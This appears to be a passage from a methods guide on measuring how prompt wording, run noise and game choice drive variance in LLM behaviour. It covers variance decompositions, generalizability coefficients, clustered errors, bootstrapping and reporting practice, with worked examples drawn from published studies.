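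Var(move) = E[Var(move | prompt)] + Var(E[move | prompt])

E stands for an average. The formula adds the average variance within a prompt, which is run noise, to the variance between the prompts' cooperation rates.

In the example, the variances within the three prompts are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, and their average is 0.113. The rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 differ from their mean of 0.6 by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the variance between prompts is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.25)/3 = 0.127. The total variance is 0.240, which equals 0.6 × 0.4, and prompts account for 53 per cent of it.

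### Noise in the prompt averages

These figures describe thirty observed moves, but a researcher usually wants to know the model's underlying probabilities. Some of the difference between the observed rates is itself run noise. Variances calculated around a sample's own average also come out slightly too small. With V prompts and R runs of each, the standard corrections are

run variance = 0.113 × R/(R − 1) = 0.126

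prompt variance = 0.127 × V/(V − 1) − 0.126/R = 0.190 − 0.013 = 0.177

The prompts' share rises to 58 per cent.

Pairwise disagreement rates give the same variances. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed 25 per cent of the time, and half that rate is the run variance. Two runs of different prompts disagreed 61 per cent of the time, and half that rate, 0.303, is the sum of the prompt and run variances.

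The true sum can't be 0.303, because a choice between two moves never has a variance above 0.25. The estimate is too high because it relies on only three prompts, one of which gave a very different result. Such estimates can also be too low. If the prompts' averages happen to be very close together, the estimated prompt variance is negative, and researchers usually report it as zero.

### Several games

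When a model plays several games, the variance splits into three parts. Romanou and colleagues derive this version for benchmark questions, and it works equally well for games:

Var(move) = Var(E[move | game]) + E[Var(E[move | game, prompt] | game)] + E[Var(move | game, prompt)]

The terms measure differences between games, between prompts for the same game, and between runs of the same prompt. Suppose the model's true cooperation rates under three prompts are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in one game and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in another. The games' averages are 0.6 and 0.2, which gives a game variance of 0.040. The prompt variance is 0.127 in the first game and 0.007 in the second, for an average of 0.067. The run variance averages 0.133.

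Different payoffs should often lead to different play, so a large game variance is not a fault. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) apply the same principle in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*. They asked five open models 15 everyday questions with numerical answers, such as how many trucks are needed to move a given quantity of boxes. Each question had three versions with different quantities, and each version had 50 wordings. They collected 50 replies per wording at a temperature of 1, or 7,500 replies per question.

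Run noise accounted for the largest share of the variance in every model. On the truck question, rewording explained only about 0.4 per cent of the variance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but its answer also hardly changed with the number of boxes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama responded clearly to the number of boxes and was also more sensitive to wording. A small prompt variance is therefore reassuring only if the model also reacts to changes that should affect its answer. In a game, an experimenter can check this by changing the payoffs.

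Rock, Paper and Scissors have no natural numerical values. One solution is to count each move as its own 0-or-1 variable and add up the three variances. Kunievsky and Evans instead offer a version that splits entropy:

H(move) = I(game; move) + I(prompt; move | game) + H(move | game, prompt)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. With only one game, the prompt term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the three prompts above, it is 0.42 out of a total of 0.97, or 43 per cent. The share from the uncorrected variances is 53 per cent, so shares from the two methods are not comparable.

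### How to spend thirty calls

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the model's average cooperation rate over all reasonable wordings. With V prompts and R runs of each, the standard error is

√(prompt variance / V + run variance / (V × R))

More runs reduce only the second term. The table applies the formula to the variances of 0.177 and 0.126.

| Thirty calls | Standard error | Separates prompt effects from run noise? |
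|---|---|---|
| 3 prompts, 10 runs each | 0.25 | Yes |
| 15 prompts, 2 runs each | 0.13 | Yes |
| 30 prompts, 1 run each | 0.10 | No |

With three prompts, even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the standard error only to 0.24. Thirty prompts with one run each give the most precise average, but they can't show where the variation comes from. If 18 of the 30 moves are cooperative, the model may cooperate 60 per cent of the time under every wording, or it may always cooperate under 18 wordings and always defect under the other 12. Running each prompt twice would distinguish these cases, because the two runs would disagree 48 per cent of the time if the model cooperated at the same 60 per cent rate under every wording, and never if the wording determined its move. To find out which wording lowers cooperation, a researcher needs many runs of that wording.

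New prompts also cost effort to write and check. If one prompt costs as much as c calls, the best number of runs per prompt is

R = √(c × run variance / prompt variance)

When c is 10, this is about 2.7. However, the variances come from only three prompts, so a plan based on them is a rough guide that a researcher should revise after a pilot study.

### A fair sample of wordings

The standard error formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the wordings that matter. Thirty light edits of one sentence may provide little more information than one prompt. A sample can also be too varied. Kunievsky and Evans generated 500 paraphrases by translating each question through two other languages and back into English, then kept the 50 that differed most from one another. This selection covers a wide range, but it includes a larger share of unusual phrasings than ordinary users would write,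 so it may overstate the effect of wording.

The prompts must also share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires. In the paper's test on MMLU exam questions, four prompts produced accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the estimated average. A fifth prompt lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies hit the length limit before they gave an answer. Including that prompt and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70 per cent.

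For a game, the sample should cover the personas, descriptions, layouts and move requests that the conclusion is meant to apply to, with labels and positions counterbalanced. It needs translations only if the conclusion extends beyond play in English.

### Brittlebench's shares

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of right and wrong answers into an item part and a prompt part. The item part is the variance between questions after averaging each question's score over all its versions. The prompt part is the average variance between versions of the same question. They add up each part over the benchmarks and then divide:

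prompt share = Σ prompt variance / Σ total variance

The prompt variance is an average over questions. A question contributes 0.25 if the model gets it right with exactly half of its prompt versions, and 0 if the model gets it right with all of them or none. Apart from a small correction for the number of versions, the prompt variance is half of PromptSensiScore.

Prompts accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models, including the largest, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The commercial models had less total variance. The prompts' share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions were the main source of variance on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

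Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so the variance they attribute to prompts includes run noise, and they describe their figures as an upper bound on the effect of the prompts. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 90 per cent of the time whatever the wording. With 16 versions of each question, about 94 per cent of the variance would still lie between versions of the same question and count as prompt variance. Their calculation treats run noise as negligible when decoding is nearly deterministic, which is doubtful for commercial services, given how often GPT-4o's answers changed at temperature zero in Atil and colleagues' tests. Running even a sample of the questions twice would have shown how far the bound exceeds the true share.

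The share also depends on which 15 changes Romanou and colleagues chose, some of which heavily damaged the text. They suggest that the share is high on MMLU and GPQA because many models are similarly competent on these benchmarks. This explanation is less convincing for GPQA, where the questions are hard enough that near ties between options may matter more.

Messing's figure of 2.7 per cent for MMLU looks inconsistent with a share of more than half, but it is a share of something else. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, and Messing splits the variance of an average over many questions. For one model at fixed settings, with N questions, his formula reduces to

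Var(average) = item/N + prompt/V + item-by-prompt/(N × V) + run/(N × V × R)

The item-by-prompt term covers wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. If this term and the item term each have a variance of 0.1, they contribute equally to the variance of a single answer. In an average over 200 questions and four prompts, the item variance is divided by 200 and the item-by-prompt variance by 800, so wording's share of their combined variance falls from a half to a fifth. A study of a single game has only one item, so averaging doesn't reduce the effect of wording in this way, and wording matters much more there than in a benchmark score.

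### Creative tasks and cultural surveys

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, repeated each prompt enough times to measure run noise separately from prompt effects. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model, for 12,000 replies in total. A program rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. The table shows the sources of variance in each reply's average rating and number of ideas.

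| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Runs of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt share for originality does not measure prompt sensitivity as defined here, because several of the prompts asked for different things. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Four prompts differed from the original only in minor details of wording, format, order or spelling, and they scored about the same. Analysing only those four and the original would give a better estimate of the effect of rewording, and the prompt share would probably be much smaller.

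Haase and colleagues warn against the "fixed-effect fallacy", treating the prompts in a study as if they were the only ones of interest. However, they calculated their own 95 per cent interval for the prompt share, 35.8 to 37.1 per cent, by resampling runs within each combination of model and prompt. The interval shows how precisely 100 runs estimate the share for these ten prompts, and another ten could easily give a share far outside it.

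In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compare noise with the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as religion, trust and abortion. To measure run noise, they repeated one prompt with ten random seeds. To measure prompt effects, they used 30 system prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. For each model and question they calculated

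noise-to-signal ratio = (seed spread + prompt spread) / between-model spread

Each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio had a median of 0.87 and a maximum of 5.56, and it was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent). In those 49 cases, a single answer is a poor basis for claiming that two models' values differ.

The formula adds the seed and prompt spreads directly, which gives a higher noise estimate than adding their variances. If both spreads are 0.5 and the between-model spread is 0.8, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.5)/0.8 = 1.25. For independent sources, the variances add, so the combined spread would be √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 and the ratio 0.88. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose the higher figure as a conservative upper bound. The ratio applies to a single answer. If the prompts' effects were independent, an average over 30 prompts would have less than a fifth of the noise.

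Other choices distort the commercial models' results. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini seem to have answered each of the 30 prompts once at their default temperature, so their prompt spread already includes run noise, and the ratio counts that noise again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed spread of zero because Anthropic's interface offers no seed setting, so Nguyen and Ahmad call its ratios lower bounds. But they could have measured its run noise without a seed by sending the same prompt ten times.

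Averaging over models also hid instability in individual models. The question on homosexuality had one of the lowest median ratios, 0.57, partly because several models always gave the maximum score. But Claude gave a different answer under 25 of the other 29 prompts than under the reference prompt.

### The generalizability coefficient

Psychologists developed generalizability theory to find out how many raters, questions or sessions a test needs. Its main measure, the generalizability coefficient, is the share of the variance in a set of averages that reflects real differences between the things compared:

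G = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n)

Here n is the number of measurements in each average. A G of 1 means the averages contain no noise, and researchers often aim for at least 0.80.

The meaning of G depends on what counts as the signal. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies G to the number of brands that models name when asked for recommendations. When the signal was the difference between combinations of model and question, G was 0.84 with one run and 0.96 with five. When it was the difference between five wordings of a single question to Gemini, G was only 0.27 with five runs, and reaching the 0.80 target would take an estimated 56. This low value means that the differences between wordings were small compared with run noise, not that Gemini was inconsistent across wordings. There may have been no differences between wordings, since the prompt variance was zero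 in 35 per cent of the resampled datasets.

When the aim is to compare models, differences between prompts become part of the noise. If only the ranking matters, the noise consists of the interaction between model and prompt and the variation between runs, because a prompt that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. If the actual scores matter, the noise also includes the prompt variance, and the reliability coefficient is called the dependability coefficient. The next table shows the coefficients for both cases under several designs, calculated from Haase and colleagues' variances for originality.

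| Design for each model | Calls | Ranking (generalizability) | Score (dependability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 1 prompt, 10 runs | 10 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 1 prompt, 100 runs | 100 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 10 prompts, 1 run each | 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Ten calls with different prompts give a far better comparison of the models than 100 calls with the same prompt, because a model's rank can change with the prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the persona prompt and as low as eleventh with others.

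The choice of model can also add noise. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, using one prompt per measure. On average, real differences between calls accounted for 34 per cent of the variance. Another 33 per cent came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32 per cent from models differing in how they scored particular calls. Averaging the seven models' scores gave a generalizability coefficient of at least 0.80 for ten of the 13 measures, but a dependability coefficient of at least 0.80 for only five.

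Measurements with a high coefficient agree with one another but may still be wrong. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the quality of teaching from classroom transcripts. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with experts' ratings. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of the error in matching students' learning gains, so averaging over more models or prompts would leave most of the error.

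### Confidence intervals and tests

Thirty runs under three prompts are not thirty independent pieces of evidence about wording in general. If we treated them as independent, the standard error of the average cooperation rate would be √(0.24/30) = 0.09. Clustering by prompt takes the variation between the prompts' averages instead:

standard error = √(Σ (prompt average − overall average)² / (V(V − 1))) = √(0.38/6) = 0.25

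With only three prompts, the 95 per cent interval for the average cooperation rate over other wordings extends 4.3 standard errors each way, which covers every possible rate. There is still strong evidence that these three prompts differ from one another, because the chi-square statistic is 15.8 and the 5 per cent threshold is 6.0.

The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between clusters, determines how much information repeated runs add. With R runs per cluster, the variance of the average is 1 + (R − 1) × correlation times what it would be if all the runs were independent. With a correlation of 0.58 and ten runs per prompt, this factor is 6.3, so the thirty moves give about as much information as five independent ones. The same problem arises when researchers rerun benchmark questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations between 0.59 and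 0.95 for programming problems, which means that five runs of one problem give as much information as single runs of 1.0 to 1.5 independent problems.

Collecting more data under one prompt can make an interval more misleading. Messing simulated chatbot comparisons that used one judge model and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the average over all his judges and prompts only 78 per cent of the time, because they narrowed around the wrong value. He also reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks. Its published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. None stayed separate after he allowed for variation between tasks and between harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

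The moves within a repeated game also depend on each other, so each game counts as one observation. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated less when its persona was written as a list instead of a paragraph. The drop had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points across 30 pairs of games, which gives a standard error of 6.4 points for the average drop. Treating the 600 moves made with the list persona as independent would give a standard error of only 1.7 points for the cooperation rate.

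A bootstrap handles this by resampling whole games. For conclusions about particular prompts, a program randomly draws games with replacement from those played under each prompt, keeping the number per prompt the same as in the original data. It then recalculates the result, and repeats both steps perhaps 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the results. For conclusions about wording in general, the program draws whole prompts instead, each with all its games. This requires many prompts, because three allow only ten different resamples. When comparing two models, researchers should give both the same prompts and analyse the difference for each prompt, which removes any effect that the models share.

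Studies of wording also tend to make many comparisons. Testing 15 rewordings on eight models takes 120 comparisons, and about six would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance if wording had no effect. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. It applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, 0.05/119 to the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If a few false positives are acceptable, the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits their expected share among the reported effects.

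Comparing only the prompts with the highest and lowest rates is a hidden form of multiple comparison. Suppose a model cooperates 60 per cent of the time under each of ten prompts, and a researcher runs each prompt ten times. The highest observed rate will be about 84 per cent on average and the lowest about 36, a spread of nearly 50 points even though the choice of prompt has no effect. If the researcher ran those two prompts again, both rates would tend to fall closer to 60 per cent.

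### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a table of counts for each move in each game under each prompt, with separate columns for unreadable replies and refusals. Readers can then recalculate the variances and choose their own score. For repeated games they also need the complete transcripts, since totals don't show the order of moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct their false bluff rates because they still had the raw records.

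Repeating the experiment requires the exact system prompts and next-move prompts, including the order and labels of the options. It also requires the model version, run dates, temperature, reasoning setting, token limit and any seeds, as well as the code that extracts moves from replies and its rule for replies it can't parse.

Researchers should also say which wordings their conclusion is meant to cover, how they wrote or selected the prompts, and how they checked that the prompts were equivalent. They should report the prompts they tried and dropped, so readers can judge whether the published ones are typical. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the system prompt in advance and reporting at least one alternative. Haase and colleagues ask for the variance components and their confidence intervals alongside the averages. Researchers should say whether each interval allows for other runs, games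 or prompts, since an interval based only on reruns will usually be the narrowest.
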